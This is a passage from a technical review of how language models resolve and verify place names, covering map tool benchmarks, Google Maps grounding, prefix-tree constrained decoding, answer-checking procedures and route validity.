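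The researchers compared a prompt without examples, one with labelled passages similar to the sentence in question, and one with labelled examples that contained the same name. GPT-4o's F1 score for ghettos rose from 0.41 to 0.56 to 0.60 across the three prompts, while its score for camps stayed at 0.83. Llama's score for ghettos fell from 0.57 without examples to 0.46 with examples of the same name. They conclude that good prompts can let general models beat specialized ones, and GPT-4o did beat their older system, which missed every ghetto. But Llama's results show that extra information about a name does not always help, and that a prompt that works for one model may need testing again on another.

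Most of the models in these experiments are small or more than a year old, and there seem to be no published scores for the strongest current models on choosing between namesakes. Those models would probably make better use of clues like the Putnam County dispatcher, but they would still need a clue. *DisasterTD* (2026) notes that street names, chain stores and public facilities remain difficult to resolve from text alone, and it adds image comparison to help locate them. Someone who asks a chatbot when Victoria Park closes gives it almost no clue about which park they mean, unless the system also knows where they are.

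## Giving the model live access to map tools

In most of the systems described so far, a fixed program searches the gazetteer and the language model helps choose from the results. Many newer systems let the model run the searches itself, which is known as tool calling. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it expects. To use one, the model writes a structured request. The surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes either another request or its final answer.

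Many map tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. These tools come with descriptions that any compatible model can use, so a developer can swap one set of tools for another without retraining the model.

### One question, step by step

Choudhary, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LimoBench*, built a set of 12 map tools called Limo and a test of how well models use them. Limo works on a copy of the OpenStreetMap data for West Lafayette, a university town in Indiana. One of the test questions asks for the five supermarkets nearest to the Montessori School of Greater Lafayette. A model with Limo could answer it like this:

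1. The model sends the school's name and town to the geocoding tool.
2. The tool returns a ranked list of matching places, each with an identifier.
3. The model picks the school from the list. It passes the school's identifier to the nearest-places tool, with the number 5 and a filter for features tagged as supermarkets.
4. That tool measures the distances and returns the five nearest supermarkets, also with identifiers.
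5. The model writes their names in its answer.

If the user then wants to cycle to one of them, the model passes both identifiers to the routing tool, which returns the distance and travel time. Another tool supplies the device's location for questions about what is nearby.

Even with these tools, the model can misread the question, pick the wrong record or copy a result incorrectly.

### Identifiers and visible failures

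Limo looks up place names in a separate step, and its search tools do not accept names. If the Montessori school is missing from the map, the model gets an empty list or a list with the wrong school on it before any other tool runs. It can then try another spelling, ask the user or decline. If the search tool accepted names, it would have to do the lookup itself and might pick a different Montessori school. The model would then receive five real supermarkets, correctly ranked by their distance from the wrong place, with nothing in the result to reveal the mistake.

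Identifiers also ensure that each step refers to the same place. If each tool looked up "Starbucks" separately, the search might start from one branch and the route from another. Limo rejects identifiers that don't exist and, when a call fails, returns a message explaining how to fix the call.

This protection has a gap, because Limo's tools also accept plain coordinates and check only that the numbers fall within the valid range. A model could skip the geocoder and supply coordinates from memory that are several kilometres off. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a test of travel assistants, treats it as a serious error if a model enters coordinates, station names or similar inputs that don't come from the conversation or an earlier tool result.

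*ChatPlanner* (Yang, Xue and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 45 requests for public transport journeys in London. The model extracted the station names and passed them as text to a Google Maps tool. It failed to identify a station properly in 25% of the 52 routes it proposed, often because the name was ambiguous and the tool could not resolve it. The researchers' own system first matches each name, by spelling and location, to the stop records that its route planner uses, and only 1% of its routes had this problem. Travellers could have completed 35% of GPT-5's routes and 99% of the other system's, but this gap is only partly due to station names, because the researchers' system also leaves the whole route calculation to a conventional algorithm.

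In the London experiment, Yang and colleagues told GPT-5 to search two journey-planning websites whenever Google Maps returned no valid result. The model then had to extract the journey from a complicated web page, and it sometimes left out a step. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite approach in a research system at Google. The system's instructions tell the model not to fall back on web search when a dedicated data source is available, and to treat an empty result from an authoritative source as a finding. This makes sense when the source has good coverage, but it would be a mistake with a source like the US government's gazetteer, which no longer lists any trails.

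### The West Lafayette test

LimoBench has 82 questions. Seventy name places and categories in plain terms, ten for each of seven operations, and the other 12 use informal wording. The map covers 35.7 square kilometres and 494 points of interest. The last column gives the scores of GPT-6 Luna, a lightweight OpenAI model, when it had Limo's tools.

| Operation | Example | What counts as correct | Score with Limo |
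|---|---|---|---|
| Geocoding | Coordinates of a gym | Within 50 metres | 100% |
| Reverse geocoding | What is at these coordinates? | The right place or address | 100% |
| Direction | Compass direction from a restaurant to a university building | The exact one of eight compass points | 100% |
| Routing | Cycling distance from an education centre to a church | Within 1% or one metre | 100% |
| Range search | Pharmacies inside a given rectangle | Overlap with the correct list | 99.3% |
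| Nearest places | Five supermarkets nearest to a school | Overlap with the correct list | 98.9% |
| Spatial join | Every car repair shop and pub within 200 metres of each other | Overlap with the correct pairs | 97.2% |

For the last three operations, the overlap score is

score = 2 · (items in both lists) / (items in the answer + items in the correct list)

An answer that gave four of the five supermarkets and nothing else would score 8/9, or 0.89.

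The 50-metre limit for geocoding is over 3,000 times stricter than the 161 kilometres common in research on toponym resolution. It suits questions about shops and addresses, but a model can give roughly correct locations within a town and still score close to zero.

Without tools, models from different developers scored between 0.5% and 12.0%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scoring highest. In a separate comparison of OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS 120B scored zero. GPT-6 Luna scored 3.1%, with 2.9 points coming from questions about direction. It got 20% of those right, while random guessing among eight compass points would get 12.5%.

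In a smaller trial in four cities, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash had average errors ranging from hundreds of metres to several kilometres. The errors were generally smaller in Chicago and New York than in West Lafayette and Indianapolis, which fits other evidence that models are most accurate about much-visited places. The ungrounded models might therefore have scored somewhat better in a test in Manhattan.

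Longer reasoning barely helped, since a model cannot work out where a gym is if it never learned the location. GPT-6 Luna reached 4.3% at the highest setting, but it took 28.5 seconds per question instead of 6.2 and cost about four times as much.

With Limo, GPT-6 Luna's score on the 70 questions rose from 3.1% to 99.3%. The average time per question hardly changed, at 6.4 seconds. The model used 7.7 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), because the tool descriptions and results go back into it at every turn. Each question cost 2.2 times as much, up from $0.00019 to $0.00042, which is still less than the $0.00074 for long reasoning without tools.

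Most other models did about as well. Scores with Limo ranged from 92.2% to 100.0% across developers. Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Sol both got everything right, but Gemini cost about eleven times as much per question as GPT-6 Luna. GPT-OSS 120B did worst, scoring 73.6% and making more than one failed call for every two questions. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax had slightly more failed calls but scored 99.7%, so it must usually have recovered from them, probably with the help of clear error messages.

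### The errors that remained

GPT-6 Luna scored lowest on spatial joins, and Choudhary and colleagues attribute part of the low score to one question. In two of three runs, the model searched for places whose names contained the category word instead of places tagged with that category, so it performed the join correctly but on the wrong list of places.

The 12 informal questions still depend on the model's own knowledge. To answer where the Boilermakers play their home football games, the model has to know that they are Purdue University's team and find their stadium. Another question mentions "PMU", meaning the Purdue Memorial Union, which OpenStreetMap lists as Purdue Student Union. A search based on spelling would not connect these names. GPT-6 Luna scored 95.8% on these questions with low reasoning effort, 97.2% with medium and 100% with high. More reasoning may help here, but the whole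 difference comes from three wrong answers in 108 attempts.

Two of those three answers started from the wrong Starbucks. The question described the branch next to a Chipotle, but the model chose another. Checking identifiers cannot prevent this kind of false match. The third answer included a shipping business that did not belong on the list. None of the three errors involved a failed tool call, so the model received no error message.

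### Why two other toolsets scored lower

Choudhary and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Luna two open-source toolsets from the developers NERVsystems and a-tsitanov. All three ran on the same map extract.

| Toolset | No dedicated tool for | Accuracy | Tool calls per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limo | None of the seven | 99.3% | 2.66 | 19,200 |
| a-tsitanov | Routing, direction, joins | 75.8% | 4.10 | 46,900 |
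| NERVsystems | Direction, nearest places, joins | 50.8% | 5.32 | 32,200 |

GPT-6 Luna scored 0% on routing with the a-tsitanov tools because they have no routing tool, and 0% on joins with the NERVsystems tools because they have no join tool. The model can't calculate the road distance between two places to within 1% from their locations alone. Without a join tool, it has to collect every car repair shop and every pub, then compare each shop with each pub itself.

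The model could sometimes make up for a missing tool. A perfect score on the four operations that a-tsitanov supports would give only 57% overall. The actual figure was 75.8%, so GPT-6 Luna must have averaged at least 65% on direction and joins. Much of that performance is probably due to the toolset letting the model write its own database queries. This approach is flexible, but it uses more tokens because the model has to learn how the database is organised and write a correct query while it answers.

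The comparison favours Limo in at least one respect, because the routes in the answer key come from GraphHopper, the routing engine Limo uses, while the NERVsystems tools use a different one. Two engines can return slightly different but reasonable routes, and a route that is 2% longer counts as wrong. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect both the design of the tools and the services behind them. The gap on joins, for which one toolset has no tool, is better evidence about design than a gap on routing would be.

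### What the score does not cover

The near-perfect scores are good evidence that a cheap model can answer street-level questions when a suitable tool can retrieve the right record, but they are much weaker evidence about invented places.

Limo and the answer key use the same map data and much of the same software, so a score of 99.3% measures agreement with OpenStreetMap, which may differ from the town itself. If the map still shows a café that closed last year, the tool will return it and the answer will match the key.

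The researchers also kept only questions that the database can answer. None asks about an invented place or a real one missing from the map, so a system's score cannot fall because of gaps in the map's coverage or because the system never declines to answer. A later section covers tests with unanswerable questions.

Using one small town also removes most of the ambiguity in place names. The map contains only West Lafayette, so a search can't return a place with the same name in another state. The two Starbucks errors came from the ambiguity that remained.

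### Harder tasks with map tools

Models do much worse when the request is less tidy. *MCP-Universe* (August 2025) tested models on real tool servers, and each succeeded on fewer than 35% of the location and navigation tasks. Models have improved a lot since, but a much newer test gives similar figures.

In *LiveGeo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 31 tools and 1,237 tasks in Shanghai, Tokyo, Singapore, London, New York and Cape Town, using data mainly from Google. One task asks for a quiet vegetarian café within ten minutes' walk of Oxford Street that takes reservations. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best both at finding places like this, with a success rate of 38.0%, and at identifying a particular place from clues, with 37.1%.

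These tasks are harder than LimoBench's, and the scoring can be stricter. Some tasks may require the model to back a correct answer with tool results, so a lucky guess from memory can count as a failure.

Zhou and colleagues classed 37.3% of failures as "evidence hallucination", in which the model made claims about places that its tool results didn't support. Another 20.4% came from searches that did not fit the request, and 16.1% from not checking the details that would have distinguished the candidates. Language models assigned these causes, so the percentages are approximate. *Behavior2Trip* (2026), a study of personalised trip planning, also reports that models occasionally recommend places that are not in the database they were given. Access to a tool therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use it for every place it names.

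Sometimes the map tools themselves cause the errors. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) summarises an error analysis of Spatial-Agent, a system that answers questions with map services. Poor data from those services caused 45.6% of its failures, search results that did not match the request caused 33.8%, and the way the model planned its steps caused none. The contrast with LiveGeo suggests that the main source of error depends heavily on the task and the data, so developers would need to examine their own system's failures before deciding what to fix.

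A correct lookup can also go out of date while the model is still working. In 149 of the LiveGeo tasks, Zhou and colleagues changed the conditions partway through, for example by making a restaurant unavailable. Average success fell from 19.1% to 5.7%, even when the only changes were related to the task. In 31.1% of the runs that had already looked up the affected information, the model never checked it again. Outdated lookups matter more for an agent that spends an hour booking a trip than for a chatbot that answers in ten seconds.

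### Grounding with Google Maps

Developers who use Google's Gemini models can give them map access through a ready-made service called Grounding with Google Maps, which is off by default. Once a developer turns it on, the model checks whether Google Maps could help with a prompt, such as one about nearby coffee shops. If so, the service searches Google Maps for places, addresses, opening hours, reviews and photos, and the model generates its answer from the results.

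The developer can also supply the user's coordinates. Google says these affect local searches such as "near me" but are unlikely to influence a search for a specific place, so they might not be enough to settle which Victoria Park the user means.

The model doesn't have to use the service even when it is on. Google notes that a response written without it contains no grounding metadata, the block of data listing the sources. An application can check for that block and treat an answer without it as ungrounded. But if the block is missing, the application may not be able to tell whether the model never searched or searched and found nothing. This difference is important when a place is invented, and Limo's separate lookup step shows which of the two happened.

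Gemini can also choose between Google Maps and ordinary web search when a developer turns on both. Google's *Your AI is now a local expert* says Gemini would use web search to find the best things to do in Barcelona, but Maps to check whether the Sagrada Família is open now. A request for the seven best hot springs in Tasmania is more like the first example, so Gemini could easily use web search and might find an article like the one that included the invented Weldborough Hot Springs.

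When the model does use Maps, the response contains three things:

- the text of the answer
- a list of sources, each with a title, a link and Google's identifier for the place
- a list of passages in the text, each marked by its start and end and linked to one or more of the sources

An application must show the sources directly after the text they support, and users must be able to see them within one click or tap. Each source needs its title, a link and a credit to Google Maps. Google exempts place identifiers from its limits on keeping Maps data, so developers can store them and a program can use them to check the answer later.

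Linking individual passages to sources shows which sentences have no source. If an answer names five cafés and only four appear in linked passages, the fifth may have come from the model's memory.

A link does not prove that the text and the source describe the same place, though. In a sample response that Google gives developers, a sentence about an American restaurant called CanteenM links to a source titled "Heaven on 7th Marketplace". These may be two names for one business, or the example may contain a mistake. A program that checked only whether a source was present would accept the sentence in both cases.

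Google's service costs $25 per 1,000 grounded prompts, or 2.5 cents each. That is about 60 times what GPT-6 Luna cost per question with Limo, although the Limo figure excludes the cost of running the map database. The business version searches only for places by default, and Google offers directions only to selected customers as a preview. Google warns that results may differ from actual conditions, and its terms for the Gemini API prohibit high-risk uses such as emergency response.

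Google states that Grounding with Google Maps reduces hallucinations, but its documents give no error rate, and there seem to be no independent measurements. In the closest available test, which was Google's own, Slonim and colleagues gave two Gemini models 220 questions, with and without a bundle of Google Search, Grounding with Google Maps and a tool for running code. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.5 out of 100 without the bundle and 40.0 with it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37.1 and 37.8. With Google's specialised mapping tools, the two models scored 86.0 and 84.5.

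This result is weak evidence against Maps grounding, because Slonim and colleagues wrote the questions around their specialised tools and did not test Maps grounding separately from the rest of the bundle. A typical question asks which Nebraska county is farthest from Carhenge, a local landmark, and what that county's median age was in 2019. A place search can find Carhenge, but answering also requires the boundaries of every county and a table of census figures. The scores therefore give almost no indication of how often a Maps-grounded answer contains an invented café or the wrong opening hours.

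## Checking every place in an answer against a record

A model with map tools can still name a place that none of the tools returned. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on travel planning and required every flight, hotel and attraction in a plan to match a record in a database the models could search. Apart from meeting the travellers' unstated needs, the strongest model, GPT-5.6, met each requirement at least 86.7% of the time, so up to about 13% of its plans may have included something the database lacked.

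Two safeguards can stop such names. One restricts what the model is able to write, and the other checks the finished answer.

### Restricting the model to listed names

A language model writes a name in pieces and gives every possible next piece a probability. Before each choice, a program can remove the pieces that don't lead to a name in the database. De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, built GENRE this way, so it could write only the titles of existing Wikipedia pages.

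GENRE keeps the titles in a prefix tree, where names that begin the same way share a branch. About 6 million titles take up roughly 600 megabytes. The score of a title is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

score(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

where x is the input text and y₁ to yₙ are the pieces of the title. Scoring all 6 million titles would take too long, so GENRE follows only the most promising partial titles, typically about ten at a time.

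A tree with three Tasmanian names shows how this works. It uses whole words as pieces, although real models often split words further.

```
start
├── Weldborough
│   ├── (end)
│   └── Hotel ── (end)
└── Hastings
    └── Caves ── (end)
```

Suppose a user asks for the name of a hot spring in Tasmania. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Weldborough" as the first word and 0.3 to "Hastings". After "Weldborough", it assigns 0.9 to "Hot", 0.06 to ending the name and 0.04 to "Hotel". After "Hastings", it assigns 0.8 to "Caves". Without the tree, it would most likely write "Weldborough Hot Springs". The tree has no branch for "Hot" after "Weldborough", so the program removes that word and the model cannot write the invented name.

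The result then depends on what the program does with the probability it has removed:

| Name | Model's own probability | Share among the three names | Probability if rescaled at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weldborough | 0.036 | 12% | 40% |
| Weldborough Hotel | 0.024 | 8% | 27% |
| Hastings Caves | 0.240 | 80% | 33% |

In the last column, the program rescales the remaining options at every step to add up to 1, then picks at random. It ends up in Weldborough two times out of three because it chooses the first word before finding that the likely continuation is missing. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this bias and speed as the two main problems with prefix trees. GENRE does not rescale, and it compares several partial names at once, so it would rank Hastings Caves first. De Cao and colleagues tried both versions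 and found that GENRE's worked better.

The restriction helps with ordinary names. Letting GENRE write any Wikipedia title but nothing else raised its average score across six test collections from 79.6 to 85.1.

A chatbot also has to write ordinary sentences, which a tree of names can't contain. For longer texts, GENRE copies the text freely until it writes a marker that opens a link, and the tree restricts its output only inside the link. A chatbot could mark place names in a similar way, but it could still write an invented place outside the marked names, so the answer would need a check afterwards.

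### Why a listed name may be the wrong place

The tree guarantees only that the name is in the database. "Weldborough" is in the database but is a wrong answer to a question about hot springs. The tree holds no information about springs, so in the example the model chooses Hastings Caves because it happens to associate that name with the question.

A tree of names also can't distinguish places that share a name, since it has a single path for "Victoria Park", whichever one the user means. Wikipedia avoids this by giving every page a unique title, and a gazetteer can avoid it by using a tree of identifiers. *Instructed Language Models with Retrievers Are Powerful Entity Linkers* (2023) points out that even with unique titles, a model that sees no descriptions may confuse entries with closely related names.

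If every path in the tree ends in a place, the model has to name one even when no listed place fits, so the tree needs a "no match" option. *WebIE* (2023), which extracts facts from web pages, has a working version. The model first either returns an empty answer or begins a fact, and a tree of Wikipedia titles constrains its output only if it begins a fact.

An exit offered only at the first step may come too early to catch invented places. In the Tasmanian example, there is no sign of a problem until after "Weldborough", when the permitted options hold only 10% of the model's probability. A system could offer the exit at every branch, or treat such a drop as a warning that the model was about to write an unlisted name. No published work seems to have tested either idea on place names.

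### A tree of eleven million places

*Revisiting General Map Search via Generative Point-of-Interest Retrieval* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes GenPOI, the largest recent use of this method with places, and tests it on search logs from Tencent Maps in China. GenPOI writes an identifier for each place instead of its name. The identifier starts with six characters of a geohash, a code that divides the map into smaller and smaller cells, so nearby places usually share their first characters. Three more pieces encode the kind of place, and an extra one separates any duplicates.

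The tree reduced the share of identifiers that matched no place to 0%, from between 52% and 83% depending on the dataset and the number of results. The earlier range is weak evidence of how often models invent names, because most random combinations of these codes are meaningless. The 0% result shows that the guarantee holds for a database of 11.6 million places.

Finding the right place was harder. The place the user had chosen was among the first ten results for 71–73% of searches in five cities and 64–66% nationwide. The searches were vague, such as one for a nearby park, so some of the other results may also have been good.

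Valid results could also be far away. GenPOI therefore has a small classifier that estimates how local a search is, because people travel further to an airport than to a toilet. The program then forces the first few geohash characters to match the user's location. In the smaller of two models, this cut the share of results that were more than ten times as far away as the chosen place from 5.69% to 0.93%. It also made the search about 20% faster.

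The researchers filled the database with places that users often clicked on, so a real trailhead that few people look for might not be in the tree, and then the model could never name it. However, developers can add places without retraining the model.

*Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes trees that also leave out items for other reasons, such as age. A travel system could leave out closed restaurants in the same way, if its database records closures. The paper also reports that simple versions of these trees are too slow on the chips that run large models, and it proposes a faster design.

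### Checking the finished answer

The second safeguard works with any model, because it needs only the text of the answer. It can follow these steps:

1. Extract every place name, along with anything the answer says about the place's type, the area that contains it and its distance from other places.
2. If a tool returned the place with an identifier, fetch that record. Otherwise, search the gazetteer for the exact name and its listed variants.
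3. Discard candidates of the wrong type.
4. Discard candidates outside the stated area.
5. Discard candidates too far from the user or from the other places in the answer.
6. If one candidate remains, keep the name. If several remain, use the context to choose one, or mark the name as unresolved.
7. If none remains, search again with looser matching and repeat steps 3 to 5. If exactly one candidate passes, repair the answer by writing the name as it appears in the record. Otherwise, remove the place.
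8. If a model rewrites the answer to fill the gaps, run the whole check again, because the model may have added new names.

The check misses any name that the program fails to extract in the first step. *Geolocating News about Extreme Climate Events* (2026) compared three extraction tools on German news. For most articles, only 40–80% of the names found by either of two tools were found by both. Extracting only part of a name is just as bad. If a tool takes only "Weldborough" from "Weldborough Hot Springs", the shortened name will pass every later step and the full name will never be checked.

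The check should also cover answers in which the model declines. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) examined 64 answers in which models had correctly refused to describe something that does not exist, and found that 11 of these answers contained false information about something else.

In the second step, the record has to come straight from the database. *ATLAS* (2025), a travel-planning system, at first counted any detail not in a closed database as a hallucination. When its developers switched to live web search, the model doing the searching could invent results, so they had a second model check whether each detail existed on the web.

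The distance test matters because a real place can be irrelevant. In *Comprehending Spatio-temporal Data via Cinematic Storytelling using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave a model the coordinates of a taxi trip and asked for a story that mentioned local restaurants and landmarks. The places in the story were real, but most had nothing to do with the route.

Parts of this procedure are already in use. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025) describes a program that deletes any location a model extracts from a post if it does not appear in the post. A travel assistant could check the places in its answer against its tool results in the same way. The check is simplest if the model copies names exactly, as the instructions in *Trip+* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, require for hotels, attractions, restaurants and stations.

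A model can also do the checking. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) prompts Claude 4 Sonnet to search the web for each name, including locations, and label it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". A name counts as correct only if it also fits the sentence. The third label is useful for places because it separates names the model could not verify from names that look false.

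### Weldborough Hot Springs and the cost of strictness

An exact search for "Weldborough Hot Springs" should find nothing. A looser search for any shared word finds the village of Weldborough, which is in Tasmania, exactly where the article implied the springs were. This match passes the area and distance tests and fails only the type test, because the record describes a village and the answer describes a hot spring. Without the type test, the program would accept the name or "repair" it to "Weldborough", and the reader would still go there looking for a hot spring.

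Each way of matching makes mistakes on some names, as a few examples show:

| Name in the answer | Exact name | Any shared word | Shared word and matching type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weldborough Hot Springs (invented) | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Purdue Memorial Union (real, but mapped as Purdue Student Union) | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Hot Springs, Arkansas (a real city) | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects, if the program guesses the type from the name |

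The last row is a reason to take the type from the sentence where possible. The name "Hot Springs" is misleading on its own, but "the city of Hot Springs" includes the type.

Exact matching rejects many real places. In *A Coherent Unsupervised Model for Toponym Resolution* (2018), roughly 3% of the names in three news collections had a GeoNames record that a search for the name could not find, for example because the text used an unusual abbreviation. This low figure comes from edited news with carefully labelled names. In the German articles, only 63% of 9,231 different names had a match in Nominatim and 39% in GeoNames, although some of the unmatched strings were extraction errors, not places.

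Addresses have more parts that can go wrong. *MESSY STREETS* (2026), a test of geocoders on addresses copied from web pages, traces failures to details such as a country name in another language, the Spanish "s/n" for a building without a number, or a suite number the geocoder should have ignored. Open-source geocoders were affected most.

Services that allow looser matches make the opposite mistake. According to *Wrong yet Confident* (2026), the commercial geocoder HERE replaced a home address with a business, landmark or public building in ten cases. The worst result was 107 kilometres off, even though HERE gave it the label for its most precise matches. A checker that relied on this label would have accepted the result, so checkers should compare the returned name and location with the answer.

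Searching a small area first makes loose matching safer, because fewer wrong places can match, but it still requires judgement. *Structured Maps for Landmark-Based Route Instructions with LLMs* (2026) matched landmarks from written directions to OpenStreetMap features within a kilometre of a restaurant. People abbreviated the names or wrote them differently so often that the researchers checked the matches by hand.

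### Two error rates

A checker can fail in two ways, and each needs its own measure:

false acceptance rate = invented names accepted / all invented names tested

false rejection rate = real names rejected / all real names tested

*HalluLens* (2025), a general test of hallucination, uses the first term for models that describe things that don't exist. For places, the term should also cover an invented name that the checker links to a real record, such as when it matches Weldborough Hot Springs to Weldborough.

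The false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate each mean little alone, because a checker can bring the first to zero by rejecting every place, or the second by accepting every place. Jung and Gonen found a milder version of this in language models, where those that most often declined to describe invented things also tended to decline more often on real ones.

A checker's value also depends on how many of the names it receives are invented. Suppose it accepts 10% of invented names and rejects 5% of real ones. If an ungrounded model produces 1,000 names and 200 are invented, the checker removes 180 invented names and 40 real ones. If a model with map tools produces 1,000 names and only 10 are invented, the same checker removes 9 invented names and about 50 real ones. A checker used with better tools should therefore require stronger evidence before it rejects a name.

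Research on linking names to databases, where a name without a record has the label NIL, runs into the same problem. *Neural Entity Linking* (2020), a survey, lists four common ways to detect such names:

- The search returns no candidates.
- The best candidate scores below a minimum.
- "None" competes as one of the candidates.
- A separate classifier decides whether to accept the best match.

None of them works especially well. *DELICATE* (2025) presents a system for linking names in historical texts and tests it with different minimum scores on two collections. The best minimum was 0.4 for the collection with many unlisted names and 0.2 for the collection with few. On the collection with few, even the best setting reached an F1 of only 0.176 at spotting unlisted names.

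Comparing spellings is not a reliable way to match a place name to a record. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) reports that rules based on how similar two names look worked less well than expected. Its best-performing method used the distance between a candidate's score and the mean. This method beat language models that could answer NIL (no matching record), so adding a "none" option to a prompt may not be enough.

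### Why the usual collections cannot measure false acceptance

Standard collections for toponym resolution score a system by how far its answer is from the correct location. An invented place has no correct location, so these collections cannot include one. They can measure how often a system wrongly rejects real places, but only for the kinds of places they include. According to *Enhancing spatial and textual analysis with EUPEG* (2020), the GeoVirus collection leaves out buildings, points of interest, streets and rivers, which are most of what a traveller asks about.

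Researchers also often remove the difficult names. Halterman kept only the 2,401 of 6,612 names in GeoWebNews that had a GeoNames identifier. *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (2024) notes that entity-linking research often ignores names without a record, and its own system assumes that every name has one.

Halterman tested the system on names whose correct record was missing from the candidates, which is a partial substitute for testing it on invented names. The system accepted a wrong record about half the time. However, these were real names from news stories, and invented names might be easier or harder to reject.

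Two studies outside this field show the risk better. *Studying Maps at Scale* (2025), which located place names found on old and new maps, compared geocoders and counted "not a place" as a separate correct outcome, although the sample was small. *Catch-Up and Come Home* (2026), an economics paper on migration, assigned countries to the locations that software developers had typed into their profiles. In a blind check of a sample, no real place had the wrong country. All the remaining errors came from jokes, fictional places and other strings that weren't places, which had been given a country from the user's profile on another website. The system would therefore have scored 100% on an ordinary test with only real places.

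### A test with planted names

Measuring false acceptance requires names that are known to be fake. A reasonable test would recombine parts of the names of real villages, parks and streets into the sort of names that models invent, such as a real village plus a feature it lacks. Each fake would need a real counterpart about as obscure, and some of the real names should be variants that the gazetteer doesn't list.

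The hardest part is making sure that the fake names don't exist. Jung and Gonen built more than 60,000 fake terms and names from pieces of real ones and dropped any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Further checks on a subset still flagged 4.6% as existing after a web search and 6.9% as variants of something in the documents. The problem is worse for short place names. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) used a program to generate 250 fake country names from the letter patterns of real ones, and only 138 passed two rounds of checks.

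Famous fictional cities are a poor replacement because, as *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions, models have probably read about them. A model may reject a city only because it recognises it from a film.

The wording of the questions also matters. Jung and Gonen asked Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash about fake festivals, conferences and similar things. It wrongly accepted 9% of them when asked whether they existed, and 28% when asked where they took place or were located. A planted-name test should therefore include questions that assume the place exists, such as "When do the hot springs open?" It should also count an answer as an acceptance if the model switches to a similar real place without saying so. *PhantomBench* leaves such switches out of its scoring.

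Models given data about a place can still make unsupported claims about it. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave models a summary of a location's surroundings and then asked questions with a false premise, such as that there were supermarkets nearby. In Chicago, the models that resisted the premise made unsupported claims 0–2.1% of the time, and those that accepted it did so 9–16% of the time.

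No published study seems to have planted invented place names in front of a system with a gazetteer and measured both error rates. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* comes close with its made-up cafés and roads, but it tests models without lookup and offers the real name alongside the false one. In *PhantomBench*, fewer than 1% of the fakes come from the category that includes places. *PhantomBench* also reports that web search often helps commercial chatbots decline, but does not measure by how much.

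*TREK* is probably the nearest test with a working database. It includes 267 impossible requests, and the model has to refuse each one and say whether the problem is a route, an entity or the budget. The hotels and attractions are all synthetic, which makes the scoring exact but also means the database has none of the gaps of a real gazetteer.

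## Checking routes as well as places

An answer can pass every check on its individual place names and still describe a journey that nobody can make. In "Walk from the lake to the hut", the lake and the hut may both have gazetteer records even if a cliff separates them. Checking the route requires data about which places connect and who may travel between them.

### What makes a route valid

Routing software stores roads and paths as a graph, a network of junctions and links. A junction is a point where ways meet or end, and a link is a stretch of road, path, railway or ferry line between two junctions. Each link has a direction, so a two-way street counts as two links. The software also stores each link's length, the modes of travel it allows and when it is open.

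A route is a sequence of links, e₁ to eₙ, that begins at the start and finishes at the destination. For a traveller who uses mode m and reaches link eᵢ at time tᵢ, the route is valid if every link exists in the graph and

- end(eᵢ) = start(eᵢ₊₁), so that there are no gaps
- m is in modes(eᵢ), so that the traveller may use the link
- eᵢ is open from tᵢ to tᵢ₊₁, where tᵢ₊₁ = tᵢ + time(eᵢ, m)

A delay on one link changes the arrival time at every later link, so a route can be valid at nine in the morning and invalid at ten. Routing software for cars also needs data on banned turns, which are rules about pairs of links.

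A made-up valley with four places shows how a route can fail:

| Link (both directions) | Length | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| Village–Lake, road tunnel | 2 km | Cars |
| Village–Pass, footpath | 4 km | Walkers |
| Pass–Lake, footpath | 3 km | Walkers |
| Pass–Hut, footpath | 2 km | Walkers, June to October |

Suppose a model writes "From the lake, walk straight on to the hut." Both places exist, but no link joins them directly, so a walker has to go over the pass, a distance of 3 + 2 = 5 km. The hut might be only 1 km from the lake in a straight line, so a test that compares their locations would not detect the error.

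Suppose the model writes "The lake is a 2 km walk from the village." This time the link exists, but it is a tunnel closed to walkers. The distance on foot is 4 + 3 = 7 km, which takes an hour and three-quarters at 4 km/h instead of half an hour. If someone asks in May how to walk to the hut, the correct answer is that no route is open.

*MapReason-OSM* (2026) turns these conditions into a test for models that can read images. The model sees a street map with marked junctions and lists the ones on its route, and a program compares the list with the underlying graph. Some tasks have one-way arrows, a closed road marked with a red cross, or stairs that a wheelchair user must avoid. In the one-way tasks, the legal route is always noticeably longer than the route that ignores the arrows, so a model can't pass by choosing the shortest line on the map. In the closure tasks, the model must also report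 whether the destination is still reachable.

### Leaving the calculation to a routing engine

A routing engine is a program that finds the best path through such a graph. The classic method is Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959. For a walker going from the village to the hut in July, it works like this:

1. The village is at distance 0. The only link open to walkers leads to the pass, at 4 km.
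2. The pass is now the nearest junction not yet dealt with. From there the hut is at 4 + 2 = 6 km and the lake at 4 + 3 = 7 km.
3. The hut is the next nearest. It is the destination, so the search stops at 6 km.
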